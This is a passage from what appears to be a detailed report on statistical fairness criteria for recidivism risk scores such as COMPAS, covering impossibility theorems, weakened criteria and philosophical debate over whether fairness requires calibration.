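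| Comparison at a threshold of 5 | Lower bound | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, white to Black | 1.31 | 1.70 |
| False positive rate, Black to white | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Share classed as high risk, Black to white | 1.31 | 1.69 |
| Share classed as low risk, white to Black | 1.25 | 1.58 |

The extra reoffenders in the data distort the base rates, and therefore the bounds. But the bound for false negatives would exceed the actual ratio only if the corrected base rate for Black defendants were more than 1.7 times the rate for white defendants.

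The gap in false positive rates was more than twice the minimum set by Camp's bounds. The bounds show that COMPAS could not have had equal error rates while keeping its calibration and score distributions, but not that the gaps had to be as wide as they were.

Camp assumes that scores vary continuously, but COMPAS gives decile scores, so the theorem applies to it only approximately. Camp cites some evidence that the ratio property is common. Gaebler and Goel found it in models of recidivism, loan approvals, police searches and law school admissions.

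Camp takes the theorem to suggest that error rates reflect differences in who enters the system as much as how the score behaves. In the four-score example, suppose police began arresting many more low-risk members of group B for minor offences, adding 1,000 people with a score of 1 to the 1,000 already there. Of the new people, 800 would not reoffend, so the false positive rate at a threshold of 3 would fall from 200/400 to 200/1,200, or 16.7%, which is exactly group A's rate. The court would still treat everyone already in group B as before, and the only change would be the additional unfair arrests.

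### An accounting identity

Impossibility theorems leave open how much a real score gains on one criterion by giving ground on another. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, by Hadi Elzayn and Jacob Goldin, gives an equation for this. It applies to any score that is well-calibrated in the whole population, whether or not it is calibrated within groups:

miscalibration + imbalance among reoffenders + imbalance among non-reoffenders = mean squared error × group difference.

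Take group B as the group of interest. The terms are as follows:

- Miscalibration is the reoffending rate of group B minus that of group A at each score, weighted and added up. The weight at a score is the share of the population with that score, times the share of those people in group A, times the share in group B.
- Each imbalance is group B's average score minus group A's within that outcome class, weighted in the same way.
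- The mean squared error is the average of (Y − S)².
- The group difference is group B's share of all reoffenders minus its share of all non-reoffenders.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. They derive the equation by splitting covariances. The covariance between outcome and group equals the miscalibration term plus the covariance between score and group. The covariance between score and group equals the two imbalances plus a part due to the different average scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders. Subtracting this part from the covariance between outcome and group gives the budget.

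In the four-score example, converted to probabilities, the mean squared error is 0.20. Group B supplies 60% of reoffenders and 40% of non-reoffenders, a difference of 0.2, so the budget is 0.04. Miscalibration is zero. Each class imbalance is 0.167, with a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.12, so each uses 0.02. Other scores for the same 2,000 people divide the budget differently:

| Score | Mean squared error | Budget | Miscalibration | Imbalance, reoffenders | Imbalance, non-reoffenders |
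|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 for all of group A, 0.6 for all of group B | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving everyone a score of 0.5 achieves class balance, but all of the unfairness is then miscalibration, and total unfairness increases because the score is less accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows because, if all three terms on the left are zero, either the error is zero or the groups have equal base rates.

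A gap that favours group A can offset one that favours group B, so a small total does not prove that every gap is small. Elzayn and Goldin stress that they are not claiming such offsets are ethically acceptable. The weights also exclude miscalibration at any score that only one group receives, as in the table's second row.

The equation also has a version for classifications, in which the budget is split between gaps in predictive values and gaps in error rates. For COMPAS at a threshold of 5, the Broward counts give a budget of 0.0263. Gaps in reoffending rates within the high-risk and low-risk classes account for 0.0116 of it, and gaps in error rates account for 0.0147. The error-rate gaps are several times larger than the reoffending gaps in percentage points, but the equation multiplies them by the difference in reoffending between the two classes, which is only 30 points. By this measure,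 COMPAS violated the criterion that Northpointe defended about as much as the one that ProPublica used.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on COMPAS data and on three standard data sets about income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model without the group variable, gradually added features, and recalibrated the models with isotonic regression. The measured total closely matched the predicted one and shrank as accuracy improved. Since the equation follows from algebra, the match mainly confirms that the recalibration worked and that the samples were large enough.

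Elzayn and Goldin's second experiment, which is more informative about practice, applied fairness methods from two widely used software packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to reduce accuracy, which enlarged the budget. They then trained a logistic regression with a penalty for class imbalance. As they raised the penalty, imbalance fell and miscalibration grew. When the penalty covered only reoffenders in the COMPAS data, the imbalance among non-reoffenders reversed direction.

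### Outcomes with more than two values

These theorems treat reoffending as a yes/no outcome. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) extends the conflict to outcomes with several categories, such as no offence, a non-violent offence and a violent offence. The result assumes that certain combinations of group, prediction and outcome occur.

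Without an assumption of that kind, the conflict can disappear. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome is a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1, such as a measure of harm. The model's only information is whether a person's outcome will be above one half, and it predicts 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. One group makes up 90% of the people above one half and 10% of those below, but within each half, group and outcome are unrelated. People with the same prediction then have the same average outcome in both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same prediction. Both criteria therefore hold, even though the groups have different average outcomes and the predictions are imperfect. A recidivism model is unlikely to sort people into halves so accurately, so the example is more useful for showing a case the theorems don't cover than for giving courts a way to meet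 both criteria.

### The conflict with equal selection rates

Calibration also conflicts with demographic parity. If a score classed equal shares of both groups as high risk at every threshold, the groups would have the same distribution of scores. Under group calibration, each group's base rate is the average of c(s) over its members' scores, so identical distributions would give identical base rates. No score can therefore satisfy both conditions when base rates differ, as Matsui Smola and Smola point out. Even a perfect score violates demographic parity, because it classes 40% of group A and 60% of group B as high risk.

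A weaker requirement is that the groups have the same average score. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this is impossible under group well-calibration when base rates differ, because each group's average score equals its base rate. It is possible under group calibration alone. For example, the relabelled scores of 3, 1, 4 and 2 average 2.5 in both groups.

A group-calibrated score could classify equal shares of both groups as high risk at a single threshold, but not if it met Camp's conditions. In the four-score example, a threshold of 3 classifies 30% of group A and 70% of group B as high risk.

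Replacing calibration with equal error rates still leaves a conflict with equal selection rates, meaning equal shares of each group classed as high risk. If both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates times (1 − FNR − FPR). With base rates of 0.4 and 0.6 and both error rates at 30%, 46% of group A and 54% of group B would be classed as high risk. When base rates differ, the gap closes only if reoffenders and non-reoffenders are equally likely to be classed as high risk, in which case the classification contains no information about who will reoffend. Chouldechova left equal selection rates out of her analysis because she found them hard to justify for predicting recidivism.

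## Criteria weakened to avoid the conflict

A score can satisfy some form of both calibration and equal error rates if one of the requirements is weak enough. Pleiss and colleagues, and later Reich and Vijaykumar, kept calibration within each group and weakened the requirement of equal error rates. Philosophers have mostly kept equal error rates and looked for a weaker substitute for calibration.

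### Replacing some scores with the group average

Pleiss and colleagues measure errors with average scores, not with a threshold. A group's generalized false positive rate is the average score of its non-reoffenders, and its generalized false negative rate is the average of 1 − s among its reoffenders. Equalizing both is class balance, which Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem rules out. Pleiss and colleagues therefore equalize only one of them, or one weighted sum of the two:

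1. Compute the chosen error in each group. Suppose it is larger in group B.
2. Compute the error group A would have if all its members received the group's base rate as their score.
3. Choose a share α of group A at random and give those people the base rate. Everyone else keeps their old score.

The share is

α = (B's error − A's error) / (A's error with base-rate scores − A's error).

Suppose each group has 2,000 members and everyone scores 0.1 or 0.9. The base rates are 0.3 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and the average score of non-reoffenders is 0.129 in group A and 0.18 in group B. If everyone in group A received a score of 0.3, its non-reoffenders would average 0.3, so α = (0.18 − 0.129) / (0.3 − 0.129), or 30%.

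| Score | Group A before: people (reoffenders) | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500 (150) | 1,050 (105) | 1,000 (100) |
| 0.3 | nobody | 600 (180) | nobody |
| 0.9 | 500 (450) | 350 (315) | 1,000 (900) |

Non-reoffenders now average 0.18 in both groups. The scores remain group well-calibrated because the people given the new score of 0.3 are a random sample of group A and reoffend at the group's base rate of 30%. Group well-calibration implies monotonic calibration, so the procedure preserves both.

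The error for reoffenders gets worse. Their average score in group A falls from 0.70 to 0.58, compared with 0.82 in group B, so the gap between the groups doubles. Something similar always happens, because the two errors rise and fall together within a well-calibrated group. Among people with a score of s, a share s reoffend, and each adds 1 − s to the error for reoffenders. The remaining share, 1 − s, do not reoffend, and each adds s to the error for non-reoffenders. Both totals are s(1 − s). Pleiss and colleagues prove that equalizing a second, distinct combination of errors would require perfect prediction.

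The procedure also does not equalize the error rates of a court's decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate in the example falls from 3.6% to 2.5% in group A and stays at 10% in group B, so the gap between the groups widens. With a threshold of 0.2, group A's rate jumps to 32.5%.

Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. It reaches equality only by making the scores worse for one group, and nobody in group B gains anything. It also discards information about people chosen by lot, so two defendants with identical files can get different scores. In the example, 150 people drop from 0.9 to 0.3, of whom 135 will reoffend, and 450 rise from 0.1 to 0.3, of whom 405 will not. They prove that, unless someone finds a better predictor for group B, no well-calibrated score could meet the same constraint with fewer errors, though another algorithm might spread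 the burden more evenly.

The procedure is not always possible. A well-calibrated score has its largest error when it gives everyone the base rate, so if group B's error is larger than group A's would be at that point, giving the base rate to any share of group A cannot equalize the two. This happens in the four-score example, where group B's non-reoffenders average 0.5 and base-rate scores would raise group A's average only to 0.4. It also happened with COMPAS, when Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalize the average scores of Black and white non-reoffenders. On income data the method worked but widened the gap in the other error. It did little harm on heart-disease data, where the groups' weighted errors were already almost equal.

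The software package AI Fairness 360 includes the procedure. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, lists the procedure as offering no fairness guarantee.

### Equal error rates for the decision only

Reich and Vijaykumar require the score to be well-calibrated within each group and the classification made from it to satisfy equalized odds. The court uses one cut-off, t, for everyone.

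The first step is to work out which classifications a well-calibrated score can produce with a cut-off of t. In each group, the people classed as high risk must reoffend at a rate of at least t, and those classed as low risk at a rate below t, because each rate is an average of scores on one side of the cut-off. An agency can produce any classification that meets this condition by using the reoffending rate of each person's class within their group as that person's score. These scores are well-calibrated, and t separates the two classes.

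Equal error rates add a further constraint. Let f be the false positive rate and r the share of reoffenders classed as high risk, both the same in each group. Let group A have the lower base rate. A suitable score exists if and only if some pair of f and r meets three conditions:

- Both groups can reach it. The point (f, r) must lie on or below each group's ROC curve for the best available predictor, with straight lines between thresholds because a rule can mix them at random.
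- r / f ≥ [t/(1 − t)] / [p_A/(1 − p_A)], which keeps group A's high-risk class at or above the cut-off.
- (1 − f) / (1 − r) > [p_B/(1 − p_B)] / [t/(1 − t)], which keeps group B's low-risk class below it.

More informative data raise the ROC curves and make the conditions easier to meet. Some solutions are trivial, such as classifying everyone as high risk when t is below both base rates.

In the four-score example with a cut-off of 0.5, both ratios must be at least 1.5 (strictly more for the second). One solution has f = 0.2 and r = 0.533:

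| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Old scores classed as high risk | 0.6, 0.8 and one in nine people with 0.4 | 0.8 only |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| New score, high risk | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| New score, low risk | 0.28 | 0.47 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 66.7%. Some members of group A with a 40% risk now count as high risk, while members of group B with a 60% risk count as low risk. Like Benger and Ligett's rule for predictive parity, this solution treats the groups differently and leaves some cases to chance. But here the score hides the different treatment, because the judge applies one cut-off to everyone and cannot see that some people in group B who score 0.47 previously scored 0.6. The agency moved them below the cut-off by merging them with lower-risk people, a method that can also disguise discrimination in a calibrated score.

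The crudest version uses only two score values per group. Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm first finds the error rates that minimize the decision-maker's loss, then finds the randomized reassignment of scores that achieves those rates with the smallest average squared change.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the COMPAS scores of 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, after converting each decile score to the observed outcome rate for the defendant's race. The cut-off matched ProPublica's threshold and corresponded to a reoffending risk of about 46%. The new scores remained calibrated, and the racial gaps in error rates disappeared. Pleiss and colleagues had found no solution for COMPAS because they wanted to equalize the average score of non-reoffenders across races, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar only needed to control which side of the cut-off people fell on.

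Their figures for the reduction in accuracy come from a second test, on survey data about whether people paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills. The test compared people with more and less education, and treated a bad loan as ten times as costly to a lender as a missed good one. Before the adjustment, the lender approved 79.5% of creditworthy people in the more educated group and 66.1% in the other. Setting both rates to 72.7% raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Keeping the scores calibrated as well did not increase the loss further, and the scores' mean squared error rose only from 0.072 to 0.073. The test equalized only one of the two error rates, so it probably understates how much full equalized odds would reduce accuracy.

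None of this contradicts the impossibility theorems, which apply both requirements to the same output. Kleinberg and colleagues require class balance of the score, which the new score fails because non-reoffenders average 0.35 in group A and 0.53 in group B, a slightly wider gap than before. Chouldechova's theorem concerns predictive parity of the classification, which also fails, at 64% in group A and 80% in group B. Camp's theorem assumes that higher scores become steadily more common in one group relative to the other. That assumption fails here because the scores alternate between the groups, with 0.28 and 0.64 occurring only in group A and 0.47 and 0.80 only in group B.

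The score still satisfies monotonic calibration, again because it is well-calibrated, but the error rates are equal only at the chosen cut-off. A court that used 0.3 instead of 0.5 would class everyone in group B as high risk, giving false positive rates of 100% in group B and 20% in group A. With the original scores, the same cut-off gave 80% and 46.7%. Reich and Vijaykumar can keep the error rates equal across a range of cut-offs by leaving a gap in the scale where nobody has a score, but this makes the conditions harder to meet and the scores less accurate.

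### Base rate tracking

Base rate tracking, which the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed in 2022, replaces calibration with a condition on averages. For scores between 0 and 1, and writing E_g(S) for the average score in group g, it requires

E_A(S) − p_A = E_B(S) − p_B.

If group B's base rate is 20 points higher than group A's, its average score must be 20 points higher too.

Stewart and colleagues show that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than group well-calibration. Under group well-calibration, each group's average score equals its base rate, so both sides of the equation are zero. The converse fails in their example, where two of three Asian people reoffend and all three score 5/6, while one of three Hispanic people reoffends and all three score 1/2. Each group's average score is 1/6 above its base rate, so base rate tracking holds, but neither group's scores are calibrated.

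Neither base rate tracking nor group calibration implies the other, however, so base rate tracking is not a weaker form of group calibration. Changing the numbers used as labels can affect whether a score satisfies base rate tracking, but not whether it satisfies group calibration. To apply base rate tracking to COMPAS, an analyst has to decide how to compare deciles with rates, and *Reevaluating COMPAS* presents four ways of measuring the result.

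The weaker condition still conflicts with class balance, which Stewart and colleagues call "equalised odds". Their proof adds one step to the proof of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. As before, let x and y be the average scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders, which class balance makes the same in both groups. A group's average score minus its base rate is then y − p(1 − x + y). Base rate tracking makes this difference equal in the two groups, and the y cancels, leaving p_A(1 − x + y) = p_B(1 − x + y). If the base rates differ, 1 − x + y must be zero, which again means perfect prediction.

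Base rate tracking lets each group's average score miss its base rate, provided both groups' scores miss by the same amount. That amount cancels when one group's equation is subtracted from the other's, so weakening the criterion this way does not help avoid the conflict. However, Stewart and colleagues note that base rate tracking can coexist with equal error rates in a decision, because Reich and Vijaykumar's scores are well-calibrated and so track base rates.

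Stewart and colleagues also consider a ratio version, in which E_g(S)/p_g must be the same in every group, and state that it too conflicts with class balance unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. That claim is slightly too strong. If x and y are the average scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders, the ratio equals x − y + y/p, so when base rates differ, y must be zero but x need not be 1. A score of 0 for every non-reoffender and 0.5 for every reoffender meets both conditions without being perfect in their sense. This exception is of little use to a court, since no real tool gives every non-reoffender a score of zero.

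Base rate tracking doesn't preserve monotonic calibration. It constrains only the groups' average scores, so an agency could reassign the existing scores within each group in reverse order of risk. The averages would stay the same, but the people least likely to reoffend would have the highest scores.

### Spanning

Nielsen and Stewart ask how much of calibration can be kept if equalized odds is required. Their answer is Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. Group well-calibration implies Spanning because it makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, and an average lies between the lowest and highest values. For example, a score violates Spanning if 25% of a group reoffend and every member has a score above 0.25.

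Here is a small example with 20 people in each group:

| Score | Group A: people (reoffenders) | Rate | Group B: people (reoffenders) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 (2) | 18% | 9 (3) | 33% |
| 0.7 | 9 (6) | 67% | 11 (9) | 82% |
| All | 20 (8) | 40% | 20 (12) | 60% |

Both base rates lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so Spanning holds. In each group, a quarter of the non-reoffenders score 0.7 and a quarter of the reoffenders score 0.3, so the score satisfies equalized odds at every threshold and class balance. Spanning, unlike base rate tracking, can therefore hold alongside both criteria when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

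A score that satisfies both Spanning and equalized odds can still be of little use to a judge. In this example, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 67% risk in one group and an 82% risk in the other, so the judge has a reason to ask which group the defendant belongs to. The agency could also replace 0.3 and 0.7 with 0.01 and 0.99 without violating either condition. It could also swap the two scores, so that most reoffenders got 0.3. Each error rate would then be 75% in both groups, so equalized odds would still hold, as would Spanning. The two conditions together therefore do not guarantee monotonic calibration, and a judge who knew only that a score met them could not tell whether a high score indicated a higher risk.

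Nielsen and Stewart accept that Spanning is weak and do not claim it is sufficient for fairness. In its favour, they point out that only a perfect score could satisfy it for every possible group, since the score must equal the outcome in a group of one. They also consider the worry that an agency could satisfy Spanning by giving one member of each group a 0 and another a 1. They reply that nobody could do this and also guarantee equalized odds without knowing who will reoffend.

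The reply works only if the error rates must match exactly. Suppose an agency gives everyone a 0 or a 1 by tossing a coin. In large groups, both error rates will be close to 50%, and the scores will span the whole scale. Any real audit has to allow for small differences, so a score with no information would pass. Eva (2024) proposed a different condition within groups in *Spanning and Spacing*, which he argues has some advantages over Spanning.

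### The Pokémon Theorem

Each of these criteria lets some unfairness through, and Matsui Smola and Smola prove that any finite list of criteria does too, in a sense they define precisely. They named the result the Pokémon Theorem after the slogan "Gotta catch 'em all."

In the basic version of the theorem, a criterion requires the average of some function of a person's features, such as the number of prior arrests, to be the same in two groups. The theorem states that if the groups' features have different distributions and every criterion on a finite list holds, another criterion of the same kind fails. For example, if everyone in one group has two prior arrests, while half of the other group has none and half has four, the groups have the same average number of arrests but different shares of people with no arrests.

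The proof treats the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and the criterion holds if that distance is zero. If every criterion on the list holds, the arrow is at right angles to all their directions. The arrow has some length because the groups differ, so a criterion that measures along the arrow itself must fail. Adding that criterion to the list doesn't solve the problem in general, because other groups could differ in a direction the longer list doesn't cover. The theorem doesn't require unequal base rates, unlike the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. Matsui Smola and Smola extend it to criteria that involve outcomes, including error rates and calibration.

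The theorem is less relevant to risk scores than its name suggests, because the criterion that fails may have nothing to do with the score. In the arrest example, the criterion would fail before anyone had built a risk tool, and one could reasonably deny that a difference in arrest records makes a tool unfair. The theorem shows that no finite list of criteria can guarantee that two groups are alike in every respect, but most accounts of fairness do not require them to be.

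A score with few values also avoids the difficulty. Group calibration of COMPAS between two groups requires ten equalities, one for each decile, and equalized odds at every threshold requires eighteen. Once those hold, the score meets every criterion of either kind. Matsui Smola and Smola themselves say that finitely many thresholds are not enough when a score can take infinitely many values, and that a finite list can certify a class of criteria with finitely many dimensions.

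The most that a well-chosen list of criteria can leave out shrinks as the list grows. On COMPAS data, the remaining difference between Black and white defendants was too small to measure with only two criteria on the list.

A longer list of criteria cannot remove the older conflict either. If a group well-calibrated score also meets the best m criteria for equalized odds, Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the average distance between score and outcome in each group is at most 1 / (√(m + 1) × |p_A − p_B|). This bound shrinks as m grows, so the score must approach perfect prediction. The bound is loose when m is small. With base rates 12 percentage points apart, as in Chouldechova's COMPAS data, it stays above the average distance obtained by giving everyone their group's base rate until m reaches about 280.

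Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that designers should choose criteria based on the people a model affects instead of working through a checklist. They suggest that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer them to calibration.

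## Whether fairness requires group calibration

Because a score usually cannot meet every criterion, someone has to decide which ones fairness requires. For group calibration, that question contains three separate claims:

- Necessity: a score without group calibration is unfair.
- Sufficiency: a score with group calibration is fair.
- Evidence: a lack of group calibration is a reason to suspect unfairness.

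The claim that group calibration is sufficient for fairness has the least support. Hu notes in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that philosophers have found none of the statistical criteria sufficient. Stewart (2022) gives a counterexample in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*. A score that assigns everyone their group's base rate is calibrated, but an innocent person from a group with a high base rate could reasonably object to getting a higher score than an innocent person from a group with a lower one.

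Group calibration also allows a score to overstate everyone's risk, as long as it does so equally in every group. Stewart suggests that accuracy may be a form of fair treatment. The serious disagreement is about whether fairness requires group calibration and what evidence group calibration provides about fairness.

### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden gives the best-known argument that calibration has a special status. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he describes a predictor that seems perfectly fair and asks which criteria it can violate.

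Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each has a label giving its exact chance of landing heads. The people then go at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads, which stands in for reoffending, if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

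Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate:

| Room | Label | People | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | 9 |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |

Ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the rooms differ on ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers:

| Criterion | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
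| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
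| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The rooms differ because most people in room A are clear cases, while everyone in room B has a coin that is close to even. The eleventh criterion is group well-calibration, which holds. Hedden's argument runs as follows:

1. The predictor is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
2. It can violate ten of the criteria, even when base rates are equal.
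3. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
4. Fairness therefore requires none of the ten.
5. The predictor cannot violate group well-calibration, because each score is the coin's true chance of landing heads.

Step 5 shows only that the test does not rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness. To argue that calibration is necessary, Hedden relies on the same-meaning argument, which Hu disputes. Hedden concludes that calibration is "perhaps" necessary and probably not sufficient, since fairness may also forbid a predictor to use race or stand-ins for race. Violations of the other ten criteria may still be evidence of unfairness. Hedden adds in a footnote that fairness may require only equal rates across groups, which is group calibration, and that the rest of well-calibration is about accuracy.

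Calibration is the only criterion on Hedden's list that the coin predictor satisfies, but a longer list would have included others. Group well-calibration implies monotonic calibration, within-group monotonicity and base rate tracking, so the predictor must satisfy these too. In the example, each room's average score equals its base rate of 0.5. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer calibration to base rate tracking.

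### Are the coins a fair test?

One could object that the predictor is neither fair nor unfair, because its predictions have no consequences for anyone. Hedden replies that beliefs alone may wrong people. In 1995 a woman at a Washington club handed her coat check to the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner there, apparently assuming that he worked at the club. Some philosophers think such an assumption is objectionable in itself. One can also add consequences to the example. If a court locked up everyone predicted to get heads, it would wrongly lock up 40% of the people who get tails in room B and 30% of the people who get tails in room A, but it would not lock anyone up because of their room.

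A more serious difficulty is that the argument depends on exact labels. In a variation devised for this report, the mint rounds its labels, so coins with a 0.6 or 0.8 chance of heads are all labeled 0.7. By luck, room A gets 15 of the 0.6 coins and 5 of the 0.8 coins, and room B gets the reverse. A score of 0.7 then corresponds to a 65% chance of heads in room A and 75% in room B. The predictor still ignores the rooms and uses all the information anyone has. It seems as fair as Hedden's, but it lacks group calibration.

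Hedden could defend calibration by answering that the criteria concern expected rates, which are equal until someone knows which coins went where. But the expected error rates are also equal until then, so this answer would also defend the criteria that the coin example was meant to rule out.

The other possible answer is that the predictor should use the room. Hedden discusses a similar case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and all those in room B have a 0.3 chance. Only a predictor that uses the room can be calibrated within each room. If fairness cannot require both calibration and blindness to groups, Hedden would rather give up blindness. Anyone who accepts this for race must hold that a score can be unfair because it ignores race, which is much harder to accept than the original example suggests.

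People also differ from coins in that a defendant's race, unlike a randomly assigned room, can affect schooling, work and contact with the police, and through them the risk of reoffending. Hedden accepts all this, but the argument needs only one case in which a fair predictor violates a criterion. The example also works without coins. If we randomly assign the people covered by a well-calibrated recidivism score to two rooms, error rates may differ between the rooms, but the score is not unfair to anyone because of their room. This holds even if injustice has raised some people's risk.

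This defence works against a criterion meant to apply to every possible group, but not against one that applies only to groups with a history of injustice. Someone can think that courts owe Black and white defendants equal error rates without thinking that they owe the same to the people in two rooms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several views of this kind. Lazar and Stone, for example, hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonable cost to others. They say that such reasons for calling a model unfair depend on social facts and need not apply in every logically possible world. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach go further and argue that relying on algorithms under structural injustice is procedurally unjust, because algorithms alone cannot identify relevantly similar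 cases well enough.

Hedden would place the injustice in the state's thresholds, its criminal law or the conditions that raise people's risk, all of which the state can change while keeping an accurate score. Similarly, a city whose congestion charge burdens poor drivers can keep the charge and cut their taxes. Hedden concedes that such changes may be politically impossible, and that there can then be good reason to alter or abandon a fair predictor. In that case, Hedden and the critics may agree on what the state should do and disagree only about whether the score is unfair.

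### Loi and Heitz: it depends on the use

Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that the answer varies from case to case. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, using an account by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. A decision-maker discriminates against one person relative to another if five conditions hold:

1. The person has a property that the other lacks, or the decision-maker believes so.
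2. The decision-maker treats the person worse.
3. The decision-maker does this because of the property.
4. The property is membership of a socially salient group, such as a race or sex.
5. Many acts of this type make members of the group, or some subgroup of them, worse off than others (or would do so), or the decision-maker acts from hostility or a belief that the group is inferior.

In the first case, Ann and Bob use a film service that estimates the chance that they will like each film. A film they like is worth 1, a film they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If the chance that they will like a film is p, watching it is worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch it if p is above 0.5. The service gives women accurate estimates and men inaccurate ones, and Bob trusts his.

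If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Ann gains 0.25 per film on average. If Bob's estimates are 0.2 too high, he watches every film with a true chance above 0.3 and gains only 0.21 on average. Men are worse off because they are men, so the service discriminates against them.

Equal error rates would not prevent this harm. Loi and Heitz imagine that men and women make equally many mistakes, always by watching a film they should have skipped. The men mistakenly watch films they had about a 10% chance of liking, and the women watch films they had about a 40% chance of liking. Each mistake leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

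In the other case, a judge detains everyone labelled high risk. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm when the judge detains someone who would not have reoffended, and none otherwise. The judge uses different thresholds for men and women so that each of the two error rates is the same for both groups. The base rates differ, so the labels lack group calibration. But men and women who would not have reoffended suffer the same average harm, so Loi and Heitz conclude that the fifth condition is not met and there is no discrimination.

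The cases differ in how a score affects the person it describes. Bob acts on his own score, so a misleading number harms him directly. A defendant does not act on the label, so the judge's decision is what matters to them.

The judge's innocence is less clear than Loi and Heitz suggest. Suppose 40% of women and 60% of men would reoffend, and the false positive rate is 30% for both. The judge then wrongly detains 18% of all women and 12% of all men. The harm is equal only among people who would not have reoffended. The different thresholds also harm a subgroup. A judge who detains women with a risk of at least 40% and men with a risk of at least 50% would jail a woman with a 45% risk but release a man with the same risk. Lippert-Rasmussen's fifth condition covers harm to a subgroup, but Loi and Heitz check only the averages.

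They acknowledge that other ways of measuring harm may lead to other requirements. Their film case is the more secure of the two, and it shows that a lack of group calibration can be a wrong in itself when people rely on the scores.

### Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee

Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, denies that fairness requires calibration and asks why algorithms should have to meet a standard that we do not apply to people. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, a book chapter, makes the same argument with a hiring example. A job attracts 500 men and 500 women. Past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. The hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex.

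| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Of these, actually qualified | 162 (84%) | 18 (27%) |
| Judged unqualified | 306 | 434 |
| Of these, actually qualified | 18 (6%) | 2 (0.5%) |

Researchers usually look for bias in hiring with an audit study, which sends employers identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass, because changing an applicant's sex never changes its verdict. Yet "qualified" is far more often true of men than of women. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that three plausible claims cannot all be true:

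- A lack of calibration is not unfair bias in hiring.
- Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
- A lack of calibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

Lippert-Rasmussen keeps the claim about hiring because giving it up has odd results. Suppose the committee added five points to every man's application. If that did not fully close the gap, men could still complain of bias against them, even though the committee was openly favouring them.

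Lippert-Rasmussen also finds no relevant difference between hiring and sentencing. If a committee and a computer made the same decision about every applicant, it would be strange to call only the computer unfair. It also doesn't seem to matter that prison is a harm and a job is a benefit, that applicants supply their own evidence, or that the state runs the courts. Lippert-Rasmussen admits that this is not a proof, but thinks anyone who sees a difference should have to identify it. The claim about sentencing is therefore the one to reject.

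The best reply is that the committee may not have violated group calibration at all. Suppose its members privately estimate each applicant's chance of being qualified, and pass everyone with a chance of at least 0.2. The following estimates, constructed here for illustration, reproduce Lippert-Rasmussen's figures exactly:

| Estimated chance | Men: people (qualified) | Women: people (qualified) | Verdict |
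|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 (0) | 414 (0) | Unqualified |
| 0.1 | 180 (18) | 20 (2) | Unqualified |
| 0.2 | 40 (8) | 60 (12) | Qualified |
| 1 | 154 (154) | 6 (6) | Qualified |

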